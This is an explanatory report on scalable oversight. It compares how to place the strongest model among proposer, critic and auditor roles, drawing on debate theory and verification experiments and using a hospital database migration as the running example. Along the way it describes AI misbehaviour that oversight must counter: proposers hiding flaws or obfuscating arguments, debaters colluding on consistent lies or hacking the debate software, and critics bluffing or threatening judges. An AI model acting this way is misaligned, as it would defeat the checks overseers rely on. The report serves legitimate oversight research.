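# Where to put the strongest model: dividing capability and compute among proposer, critic and third team

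## What are the three roles, and what is there to allocate?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. One approach gives part of the checking to other AI systems. One model writes a plan and another looks for flaws in it. A person, or a model standing in for one, then accepts or rejects the plan. In some versions, a third model audits whatever gets through or gives advice beforehand. Models differ in ability and price, so whoever sets up the system has to decide which role gets the best model and how much compute each role may use.

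### A plan for a hospital database

Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records from an old database to a new one. The records include allergies, prescriptions and test results, and the wards need them day and night. The hospital asks an AI model for a migration plan and gets a forty-page document. The plan is to copy the records over a weekend, translate the old drug codes into new ones, run both systems side by side for two days, then switch the old one off. The head of IT, who has to approve the plan, can follow each page but cannot tell whether the plan as a whole is safe.

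Suppose it has one serious flaw. Years ago the old system ran short of allergy codes, and staff began typing some allergies into a free-text field. The translation step copies only the coded entries. The side-by-side test compares the number of records in each system, and those numbers will match. After the switch, several thousand patients will appear to have no allergies.

The proposer is the model that wrote the plan, and it may also defend the plan against objections. The critic is the model whose job is to find flaws and show them to whoever decides. A good critic would look in the free-text field, find a patient whose penicillin allergy disappears in translation, and show that one record to the head of IT. She is the judge, who accepts or rejects the proposal after reading what the others say. A third team can audit the plan after the critic has passed it, perhaps by running the translation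 on a copy of the data. It can also coach the proposer before the critic sees anything, for instance by warning that old systems often keep important data in free text. This report uses "checker" for any party that examines a proposal, whether critic, third team or judge.

The judge can be a model too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a weaker model to judge a stronger model's answers. The proposer generates a solution and argues for it, the critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The paper compares this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer and no critic replies. At the hospital, consultancy would mean the head of IT hears only from the model that wrote the plan.

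### Christiano's three teams

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a version with three teams in *Adversarial collaboration*, a post on the website Arbital. (The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the same name for a joint study by two researchers with rival hypotheses.) The post belongs to a series that Christiano, in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, calls "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". He last edited the series' index page in February 2016.

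Christiano compares the problem to that of an employer who has hired people much smarter than himself. If the employer wants a good chip layout, he can test each proposal and pay for the best. If he wants a design for an AI that will act on its own in the world, testing isn't enough, because a system that acts as if it shares his values only while he is watching will pass every test. So he has to understand the proposals and reward the ones that are clearly good. But then he is paying his employees to be convincing. He could set a standard so high that only good ideas meet it, but in practice that might take more vigilance than having the idea himself.

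Christiano suggests hiring two groups. Team A tries to provide an idea that the employer thinks is good, and team B tries to convince the employer that it isn't. Christiano would consider using team B even where a clear measure of success exists, since team B can point out how a proposal games the measure. The matching record counts at the hospital are such a measure. Team B has a narrower job than the critic in Elasky and colleagues' version, who is free to agree with the proposer.

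Christiano would ideally have team B be smarter than team A, know more and have longer to deliberate. How much smarter B should be depends on how much harm delay does compared with accepting a bad idea. The hospital might pay an extra month of licence fees for the old database while a slow, strong critic works through the plan, but that does far less harm than giving a patient the wrong drug. Christiano would also like B to know everything that A knows and to listen in on as much of A's thinking as possible, which would make it very hard for A to mislead B on purpose. If the teams are machines, he says, they might even share the same mental state.

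If B is much smarter than A, it may always find some reason why A's plan falls short of the best. Christiano doesn't think this is a big problem, and he suggests several remedies. Team A can have a few rounds to defend the plan or change it in response to the criticism. The employer can reject plans only for significant flaws, so that a plan goes through even if B could improve it a little. He can also call some outcomes a tie, dropping the plan but paying B nothing. Christiano expects B to try any trick available, including emotional appeals, threats and claims that the problem is grave but too subtle to explain.

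These remedies are weaker than they seem. The judge who could not assess the plan unaided still has to decide which flaws are significant. A tie removes B's reward for bluffing, but the plan is still lost, so a critic that can create enough confusion can still block a good proposal. Christiano hopes that a good enough idea will look good however smart B is, and researchers in formal debate theory try to establish conditions under which something like that holds.

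He also worries about the opposite failure, in which team B might criticize an idea too gently because it wants the employer to accept it, and team A might propose that idea because it expects this. He would make the rewards large enough that both teams care far more about winning than about what the employer ends up doing. He would also bring in a new team A after a rejection, so that the original team cannot earn more by having its first plan rejected.

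Team C addresses the question of what team A should be rewarded for. If A only has to sound good, it has no motive to fix flaws that are hard to spot, and the employer may have to go through many rejected plans. If A has to survive B's scrutiny, it will fix more of those flaws, but it may also shape the plan so that B cannot explain what is wrong with it, which makes a plan that survives slightly less reassuring. Christiano tries to get the advantages of both with a team C that is "better-equipped than either" A or B.

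As an auditor, team C looks for further flaws in plans that have survived B. Team A neither gains nor loses from what C finds, so it has no reason to design its plan to get past C. As a coach, C works before A suggests a plan. Here A aims only to produce plausible plans, and C receives a penalty whenever the employer accepts one that B later overturns.

C seems to coach the judge, though the post does not name the party it coaches. C's stated purpose is to lower "our probability of inadvertently accepting" a bad plan, and a team A rewarded only for plausibility has no reason to act on advice about hidden flaws. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a language model that coaches the person who decides. It follows a conversation between a user and a possibly misaligned model, and after each turn it either sends the user private advice or stays silent, but it cannot block the other model's messages.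 Coaching the proposer, as in the hospital example, makes sense only where the proposer benefits from a sounder plan.

In his Arbital post, Christiano assigns the strongest model to the critic when there are two teams and to the third team when there are three. He had no experiments to support either choice, and he wrote that none of his ideas was a silver bullet.

### Capability, compute, information and trust

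Christiano asks for a team B that is smarter, knows more and has longer to think, and he worries that it could become too lenient. Intelligence, knowledge, thinking time and strictness are separate, and a developer can give a role any of them without the others.

Capability is how well a model can do the task without extra thinking time. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines it formally. Each participant *i* has a capability κᵢ, a number from zero upwards, and its accuracy before any discussion is f(κᵢ), where f is increasing. With two advisers, the basic assumption is that the judge is weaker than the better of them, κ_J < max(κ₁, κ₂). A stricter assumption makes the judge weaker than both, κ_J < min(κ₁, κ₂). If the judge is a head of IT who knows less than the proposer but more than the critic, only the basic assumption holds.

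Writing a migration plan and finding the flaw in one are different skills, and a single capability score doesn't show which a model may be better at. The generator–verifier gap measures this as the difference between how often a model judges answers correctly and how often it produces correct ones. The strongest proposer and the strongest critic can therefore be different models.

Compute is the processing that goes into a role, through longer reasoning, more attempts or a larger model. In a few minutes, the hospital's critic can read the forty pages, and in a whole night it can also run the translation on a copy of the database and compare the results patient by patient. Adding attempts helps only up to a limit when they all share a blind spot. If a model overlooks free-text fields, a hundred copies of it will overlook the one in the hospital's database. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who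 Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, model a group of AI auditors that share components with the system they audit, such as the underlying model, its training data or its tools. If γ is the probability that a shared component makes all the auditors miss a given fault, the chance that the fault escapes falls towards γ, but never below it, as the number of auditors grows.

Information is what a role gets to see. The critic might receive only the finished plan, or also the proposer's reasoning, the database itself and the logs of a trial run. The warden in *LLM Wardens* sees the whole exchange except the private reasoning. Information matters even when the checker is more capable. According to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a smarter agent can still have trouble overseeing another by controlling its reward. The overseer gives each action *y* a score B(y), an estimate of the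 action's true value U(y). Maximizing B(y) amounts to maximizing U(y) only if the score is an efficient estimate relative to the agent, meaning roughly that the agent cannot predict where the score will be wrong. If the proposer has information about the free-text field and its overseer has never seen the field, the proposer can predict such errors.

The evidence a checker sees must also be genuine and cover enough of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it, from the audited system's own account at the bottom to records from protected hardware at the top. They assess coverage separately, because an authentic record can still be incomplete. For example, a tamper-proof log that stops halfway through a trial migration is good evidence about only half the patients.

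A model is trusted if its developers have good evidence that it will not deliberately deceive them, often because it is weaker. An untrusted model may be perfectly honest, but its developers lack that evidence. A developer picking a checker may therefore have to choose between a trusted model and a more capable one.

Even a trusted checker can make the same honest mistakes as the proposer. If each misses a given fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula gives the chance that both miss it as p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 20 percent, that chance is 4 percent if the misses are independent, 12 percent if their correlation is one half, and 20 percent if the two always fail together, in which case the checker adds nothing. The judge may not correct a shared mistake either. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* assumes that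 when both advisers end on the same answer, the judge almost always adopts it.

### Two kinds of error

False acceptance is approving a flawed proposal, and false rejection is turning down a sound one. At the hospital, a false acceptance loses the allergy records, while a false rejection keeps an ageing database running for another year and makes everyone start over. A judge can avoid either error by rejecting everything or accepting everything, so neither rate tells us much without the other.

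To see how false acceptances and false rejections trade off, suppose 20 out of 100 plans are flawed. With an ordinary critic, the judge accepts 10 percent of the flawed plans and rejects 30 percent of the sound ones, which makes 2 false acceptances and 24 false rejections. A much stronger critic finds more real flaws but also persuades the judge to reject more sound plans. The rates become 5 and 50 percent, which makes 1 false acceptance and 40 false rejections. The stronger critic is worth having only if stopping one flawed plan is worth losing sixteen sound ones, which may be true for patient records but surely isn't for the layout of the staff canteen's website.

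The balance between false acceptance and false rejection changes again when the verdicts are used to train the proposer. Elasky and colleagues point out that endorsing a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward it had earned. By that reasoning, false acceptance does more harm in training, because it shapes the proposer's later plans.

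### The assignments to compare

There are four main ways to place the strongest model, and each has something to be said for it.

- The strongest model proposes: the plan is likely to contain fewer flaws to begin with, which leaves less for the checkers to miss.
- The strongest model criticizes: it has the best chance of finding a flaw that the proposer overlooked or concealed, and of showing it to the judge in a form she can check.
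- Equal models propose and criticize: neither side can win over the judge through greater skill at arguing, so the verdict should depend more on the plan.
- The strongest model audits: it has to examine only the plans that the critic has passed, so the most expensive model does its work where a mistake would otherwise go through.

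## How strong must the critic be, according to debate theory?

Christiano wanted the critic to be smarter than the proposer. Later mathematical work on debate first assumed that the two were equal, but since 2023 researchers have proved theorems that require less of the critic. In one, the critic only has to find a mistake in an argument that the proposer has written out in full. In another, it doesn't have to recognise a false claim at all. Both theorems restrict the kinds of argument the proposer can use.

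### Questioning a stronger party

Debate theory grew out of the interactive proof, which dates from 1985. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is valid. The verifier should accept a valid statement and, with high probability, reject an invalid one.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend insists that one is red and the other green. The man puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she can see the colours, she is right every time. If she made it up, she has to guess, and the chance of twenty right guesses in a row is about one in a million. The man can therefore settle a question about colour without seeing the colours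 himself, as long as he reliably tosses the coin out of her sight and remembers the result.

Complexity theorists describe a checker's limits by how its work grows with the length of the question. A method runs in polynomial time if a question of n symbols takes at most a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a school timetable without clashes may be hard to find, but a finished one is easy to check. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can settle any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover with unlimited computing power.

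Shamir's theorem needs no critic, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why AI oversight may need one. The theorem covers tasks with an exact mathematical definition, but nobody has the code for a head of IT's judgement about a migration plan. One can only ask her questions. Theorists model such judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any query in one step, and Shamir's result fails for problems that depend on an oracle. Much of the theorem's power returns if a second prover competes with the first.

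### Two debaters and a limited judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Their theorem assumes that the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that never errs, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

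With no debaters, the judge answers question q alone by computing H(q), which covers the class P. A single proposer can add evidence x, and the answer is "yes" if some x makes H(q, x) true, which covers NP. Once a critic can reply with y, the proposer needs an x that convinces the judge whatever y the critic picks:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

This class, Σ₂P, is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Each further turn adds a level. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE.

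Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of counting prime numbers. Suppose the proposer claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round, it must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to its previous claim, so at least one is false. The critic picks a half to challenge.

| Round | Proposer's counts | True counts | Critic challenges |
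|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8: 4; 9–16: 3 | 4; 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–12: 1; 13–16: 2 | 1; 1 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 13–14: 1; 15–16: 1 | 1; 0 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15: 1; 16: 0 | 0; 0 | 15 |

The judge now checks whether 15 is prime, and since 15 is 3 × 5, the proposer loses. The judge has done four additions and tested one number. Counting the primes up to about a billion would take only thirty rounds. If the proposer had said six, the critic would have had no winning challenge.

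The critic's job is much harder than the judge's. In every round it has to identify which half contains the false count, so it must be able to count primes as well as the proposer can. A critic that chose halves at random would reach the number 15 one time in sixteen. In the thirty-round debate, its chance of success could be as low as one in a billion.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how lopsided this division of work can be by counting how many bits of the debate and the question a judge must read. If the answer comes from a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, the proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the critic's pointer, that gate's output and its two inputs. This takes log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, or 23 bits for about a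 million gates. More generally, the paper proves that any problem debate can efficiently decide needs only O(log n) bits of reading, meaning at most a constant times log n. Both debaters are again all-powerful, so the result doesn't limit how much work the critic may need to do to find the bad gate.

### The case for equal debaters

Irving and colleagues want the proposer and critic to be "approximately matched in strength", because either one may be on the side of the truth. The critic has to be able to show that a bad plan is bad, and the proposer has to be able to defend a good plan. If the proposer is too strong, it may be able to tell lies that the critic cannot refute.

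The easy way to match the critic's strength to the proposer's is to use one model for both roles. The critic then knows everything the proposer knows, and in training each side always faces an opponent of its own level, as in the self-play that produced champion Go programs. Christiano had suggested that the two might share a mental state, and Irving and colleagues propose doing this by letting each debater see the other's activations, the intermediate values a neural network computes. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Even identical debaters may not have equal chances, since speaking first could be an advantage. To offset this, Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements, two debates with the roles swapped, or a points handicap like the one in Go.

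One objection is that copies may share mistakes. If both copies believed that 15 was prime, the proposer would sincerely answer seven and the critic would see nothing to challenge. Chen and colleagues criticize debate for assuming two equally able models, one of which is truthful. That assumption fails if both copies hold the same false belief, because neither is truthful even though they aren't lying.

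Copies of the same model may also cooperate. Irving and colleagues rely on a zero-sum reward to prevent this, since neither debater gains by helping the other. They considered rewarding both debaters for seeming honest but worried that the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies. Even with a zero-sum reward, a strong enough debater might break into the software that runs the debate and make both sides win forever.

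Some cooperation between the debaters may help. A proof that a winning strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap. In its model, the debaters face a series of questions without knowing exactly how the judge decides. After each debate they learn the verdict but never the right answer. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters cannot learn while they compete, but can learn with a constant number of mistakes if they share the aim of getting the answers right. The cooperating critic still raises counterarguments, but in good faith. These problems were specially built, so they show that competition isn't always the best way to train a critic, but not that it usually fails.

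### When neither side can find the flaw

The prime-counting critic wins because it can tell which half is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that critics often can't do this. They ran debates between people about physics problems, with judges who had passed a critical-reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

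Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can factor such a number in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. A dishonest proposer says the number is prime and makes two claims: it has no prime factor below some X, and none above X. The critic knows that at least one claim is false. To tell which, it would have to learn something about where the factors lie, and if it could do that reliably round after round, it would have factored the number.

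Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the proposer picks some statement A that neither side can settle, and claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

A proposer can defend a false statement F by claiming first that A is true, and second that if A is true, then F is true, where A is a statement neither side can settle. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. The proposer can split each claim again in the same way, using new statements that neither side can settle. After twenty rounds, the argument has about a million claims, one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which.

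A somewhat stronger critic doesn't solve this. Each round of splitting doubles the number of places where the flaw can be, so a critic with a thousand times the compute can search through only about ten more rounds. Giving it access to the proposer's thoughts doesn't help either, because the proposer doesn't know where the flaw is. A critic with a new kind of ability, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, would defeat the RSA argument, but the proposer can choose an argument for which the critic has no such method.

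The judge also can't simply believe a critic that insists there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could get a sound plan rejected by saying the same about an argument that is too long to check. But a judge who ignores such vague objections will accept obfuscated plans. In the RSA case, the judge might notice that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof, and Barnes and Christiano don't expect that example to be a real problem for debate. In their physics debates, however, honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument laid out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

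Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust only answers in the complexity class MA. These answers have a written proof short enough for a polynomial-time checker, which may toss coins, to verify. Debate then loses most of its reach up to PSPACE, and the debaters might as well write out the whole proof. They make an exception for arguments so robust that only many flaws together could overturn them, because a random search would probably find one of the flaws.

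### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the proposer from hiding errors by making it write out every step of its argument. The critic points to one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. At the hospital, the proposer would have to explain, field by field, how each piece of patient data gets into the new system. The critic would point to the line about allergies, and the head of IT would check that line.

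The name "doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can work cheaply. If the full argument has T steps and each question to the judge has length l, the main theorem for a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question says:

- the honest debater needs O(T log T) time, even against an opponent with unlimited time;
- the judge needs O(l log T) time;
- the number of human judgements is constant, however long the argument is.

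For a million-step argument, T log T is about 20 million, so the honest side must do about twenty times as much work as there are steps, multiplied by a constant. The theorem allows cross-examination, in which the judge or a debater questions separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. A related theorem without cross-examination lets the judge's time grow with the memory the computation uses.

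The critic can be much worse than the proposer at writing migration plans, as long as it is good at checking their steps. In the version of debate for problems where the proposer finds its own solution, the honest debaters are required to run in polynomial time only once they have that solution. A proposer with far more compute gains nothing, because it still has to write out the false step for the critic to check.

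The theorem makes two demanding assumptions. A person must be able to judge every step, and each debater must be able to predict that person's judgement of any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that the second may credit AI systems with too much ability. A critic that predicts human judgement poorly may challenge the wrong step and lose a debate it should have won.

Debate can work even when the judge doesn't always give the same answer. Suppose a proposer reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a clear flaw in its method. The proposer must state how likely a person is to agree about the flaw, for example 75 percent. If the critic objects, several people rate the study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent. This works if small errors in these probabilities don't add up too much. Specifically, if every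 probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kδ, where K is fixed. The honest debater then needs O(K²T log T) time and the judge needs O(K²) human judgements, so doubling K quadruples both. The honest side wins at least 60 percent of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure.

The proof covers random variation in the judge's answers, but not a judge who is simply wrong about some steps. In the learning model of Lechner and colleagues, such errors can multiply the learner's mistakes. For any constant d above 1, they construct problems on which the best fixed learning method makes d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner normally sees the right labels, k wrong labels add only about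 k mistakes, plus smaller terms.

The written argument may also be too long to produce. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a model may reach an answer quickly through shortcuts it learned from its training data, while an argument whose steps a person can judge could be as long as the training data. The proposer could instead write a short version in its own terms and expand only the steps that the critic challenges, but it could then fill that version with claims that neither side can settle, which would bring back the obfuscation problem.

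The two designs also differ in running costs. Irving and colleagues' design needs debates only during training, since the proposer can answer alone afterwards. In the 2023 design, the critic also works after training, and users trust the proposer's output only if the critic has pointed out no flaw. The developer therefore has to pay for a critic on every task.

### Prover-estimator debate

Researchers introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025 to allow short, expandable arguments again. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents the corrected version, with the proposer as the "prover" and the critic as the "estimator". The critic now only has to give probabilities rather than find the false claim, and the proposer has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

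1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question. The critic gives the probability that the right answer is "yes", and the proposer earns a small reward to the extent that this agrees with its answer.
2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into q smaller claims.
3. The critic gives a probability for every combination of true and false among those claims.
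4. The protocol works out what the critic's new probabilities imply for the original question. If that differs from the critic's earlier figure in the direction the proposer named, the proposer gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the proposer loses.
5. The proposer picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that claim, with higher stakes each time.
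6. At the bottom, a human judgement takes the place of the critic's new probabilities.

Suppose the proposer splits a false statement into ten claims, all of which must be true for the statement to be true. One claim is false, but nobody can tell which. The critic can say that exactly one is false and give each a 10 percent chance of being the false one, which is consistent with the original statement being false. To win much, the proposer has to find a claim where the critic is badly wrong, but it will probably pick a true one, to which the critic gave 90 percent, so the critic is off by only 10 points. If the proposer does the same one level down, the critic is off by about 1 point.

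The main theorem covers questions where both a right "yes" and a right "no" have a proof that someone could check in polynomial time with access to human judgement. It also needs a way to split each question into q claims, over d levels. For an honest proposer to do well, there are two more conditions:

- Provability: with probability at least 1 − γ over the questions, one strategy available to the proposer answers the original question and every claim in the breakdown correctly, down to the details at the bottom.
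- Stability: also with probability at least 1 − γ, if each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated. (The letter ρ here measures sensitivity, not the correlation in Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula.)

The stability parameter ρ depends on how the claims support the conclusion. If a majority of studies decides whether a drug works, and two-thirds support it, ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all q claims to be true, ρ is q. The definition uses each claim's overall chance of error. An earlier preprint used conditional probabilities instead, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and fixed the mistake.

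Under both conditions, some honest strategy earns the proposer at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, for at least a 1 − 2γ share of questions, whatever the critic does and however much compute it has. Christiano worried, among other things, that an over-strong critic could block a good plan, and this guarantee prevents that when the argument for the plan is stable. A proposer with a correct but delicate argument may still lose. The protocol allows these false rejections for the sake of safety.

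The protection against a dishonest proposer needs neither condition. For every proposer strategy there is a critic strategy that keeps the proposer's average reward to at most

P(proposer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin of error that the designer chooses. The critic strategy is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) for questions of length n, and each gate in it may query the proposer's strategy. So this critic needs no ability that the proposer lacks. It can be a program that calls a copy of the proposer many times and combines the answers. Unlike a critic in Irving and colleagues' debate, it can win without knowing which claim is false.

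"Small" here means polynomial in n, with q constant, but the numbers can still be huge. Consider an example with three claims per split, three levels and ρ equal to 2. A companion theorem sets η to ε/ρ^(d+1) and, with ε at 5 percent, guarantees a proposer that is right more than 75 percent of the time. The formula then gives about 1.4 billion gates for each bit of the question, ignoring the hidden constant. The breakdown has only 27 claims at the bottom, so the judge would do better to check them all. These figures are upper limits from a proof, and a trained critic might need far fewer gates. In theory, the method helps only when the full argument is enormous and the conclusion depends little on any one claim.

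The companion theorem holds for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here the proposer) commits to a strategy and the other (the critic) responds to it. The theorem requires provability and stability to hold with probability at least 1 − ε/ρ^(d+1). A critic that works against one proposer may not work against the next, so a developer who upgrades the proposer should expect to retrain the critic too.

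### A critic that only samples

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic an easier job. The proposer splits its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. The critic can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, and if the objection is correct, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues on that claim until a person can judge what remains.

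Suppose a conclusion is true only if a majority of 99 papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must fail to support it, so a critic that picks one of the 66 at random has a better than one in four chance of finding a false claim. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, one bad paper could overturn the conclusion, and the critic objects that the argument is too sensitive. When some claims matter more than others, the critic solves a standard optimization problem to find how often to pick each.

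If sensitivity is at most ρ at each of d levels, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever the proposer does. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions raise the chance of catching a false answer to 95 percent. Checking everything in a three-level argument with 99 claims per split would take 970,299 judgements. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average. Following the rules honestly is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, so the critic doesn't have to adapt to a particular proposer.

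As Li and colleagues point out, the critic has to understand how the claims support the conclusion, but it doesn't have to decide whether any claim is true. So in principle it can be much weaker than the proposer, which still has to be able to solve the smaller problems. But a weak critic needs more repetitions, each of which may require a human judgement.

A stronger critic cannot reduce that number by much. Li and colleagues prove that if the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to it. In the example above, being right 95 percent of the time takes at least 58 queries. The bound holds even if an honest critic works with the judge, sees the whole argument and has unlimited computing time. But it includes the critic's own queries about human judgement, so a critic that had already learned the judge's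 standards in some other way might need fewer.

For some tasks the critic may be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues design interactive proofs with a single prover for computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgements change. If the result survives errors in a fraction ε of the judgements, one of their protocols needs only O(1/ε) queries, which is on the order of a hundred when ε is 1 percent. The protocol assumes that a cheating prover has only polynomial time and that everyone knows the form of the computation in advance. They note that a verifier would have to check every judgement if the result depended on all of them being right.

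The claim that the hospital's migration plan loses no patient's allergy record depends on every record, so it is as sensitive as a claim can be. But the flaw in the plan affects thousands of patients. If it affects 5,000 out of 100,000, a checker that compares the complete old and new records of 60 randomly chosen patients has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing allergy, and a fairly weak model could make the comparison. The same check would almost certainly miss a mistake in a single patient's record. The hospital could make the plan less sensitive by having nurses confirm allergies when patients are admitted, so that one lost record no longer leads directly to a wrong prescription.

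## How much weaker than the proposer can a checker be?

In theory, a weak critic can catch a much stronger proposer's false claims by sampling claims at random, but only if the proposer sets out a robust argument claim by claim. Most checkers instead get something like a finished plan, a proof or a piece of code, and have to find the flaws themselves. Researchers have measured how well models of different strengths do this, mostly in mathematics, where experts can establish which proposals were right.

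### Is checking easier than proposing?

Much of scalable oversight relies on the idea that checking takes less ability than proposing. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike applies the idea to code. People often miss bugs in a large program, but if a model points to a possible bug, they can tell much more easily whether it is real.

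John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that this doesn't hold in general. Sudoku belongs to NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it only shows that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy to begin with. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy for the proposer, who can choose a simple program, such as a single line that prints "hello". But the checker has to handle any program it is given, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

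One reply is that a checker can refuse hard cases. The head of IT can turn down any migration plan she can't follow and ask for a simpler one, so she doesn't need a method for assessing every conceivable plan, though she will reject some good ones. Wentworth answers that a proposer under pressure to pass will look for plans that seem clear but aren't. He also thinks everyday experience makes checking look easier than it is. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less work than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake.

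In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, and says that if it is, people can safely delegate work in a very broad sense. Wentworth doesn't think it is generally easy, and he traces a large difference in their outlooks to this disagreement.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating two jobs as one. Leike's example is about confirming a flaw, which is the judge's job, and Wentworth's is about finding one, which is the critic's. So a judge much weaker than the proposer may be good enough even where a critic that weak isn't, as in the prime-counting debate. Wentworth has doubts about judges too, because juries often get cases wrong even after a lawyer has pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

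If a question has a single right answer, the checker can also fall back on solving it independently and comparing the answers. Checking then never has to be harder than solving, but this works only if the checker is capable enough to be the proposer.

### Stronger proposers make subtler mistakes

In an early OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticize summaries of texts. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also wrote answers that were harder to criticize. On most tasks the first effect was stronger, so larger models were better at criticizing their own work. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models left relevant knowledge about flaws out of their critiques.

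Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *Variation in Verification* by varying the problem, the proposer and the checker one at a time. They had each of 15 models, ranging from open models with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, check the answers of all 15. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts, and each had a known correct answer. The checker saw the question and the proposed solution, reasoned about them and judged the solution correct or incorrect.

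Harder problems led mainly to more false rejections. The share of wrong answers that checkers caught showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues think false rejections rise because checkers tend to re-solve the problem and compare their solution with the proposal, and on hard problems their own solution is often wrong. In 39.1 percent of the false rejections on hard problems, the checker's reasoning contained a mistake of this kind.

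Stronger proposers led mainly to more false acceptances. The checker Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 percent of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but 83 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

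This can cancel much of the benefit of a better proposer. Suppose a weak proposer gets 40 answers in 100 wrong and the checker catches 68 percent of them, so about 13 wrong answers get through. A stronger proposer gets only 15 wrong, but the checker catches only 17 percent of them, so about 12 get through. The user gains 25 right answers, but almost as many errors go undetected.

Zhou and colleagues observed something similar when they kept only the answers that GPT-4o accepted. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B led the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points before GPT-4o's check and by 2.5 points after it. So with a good checker, a developer may lose little by using a weaker proposer, at least on problems that the weaker model can often solve.

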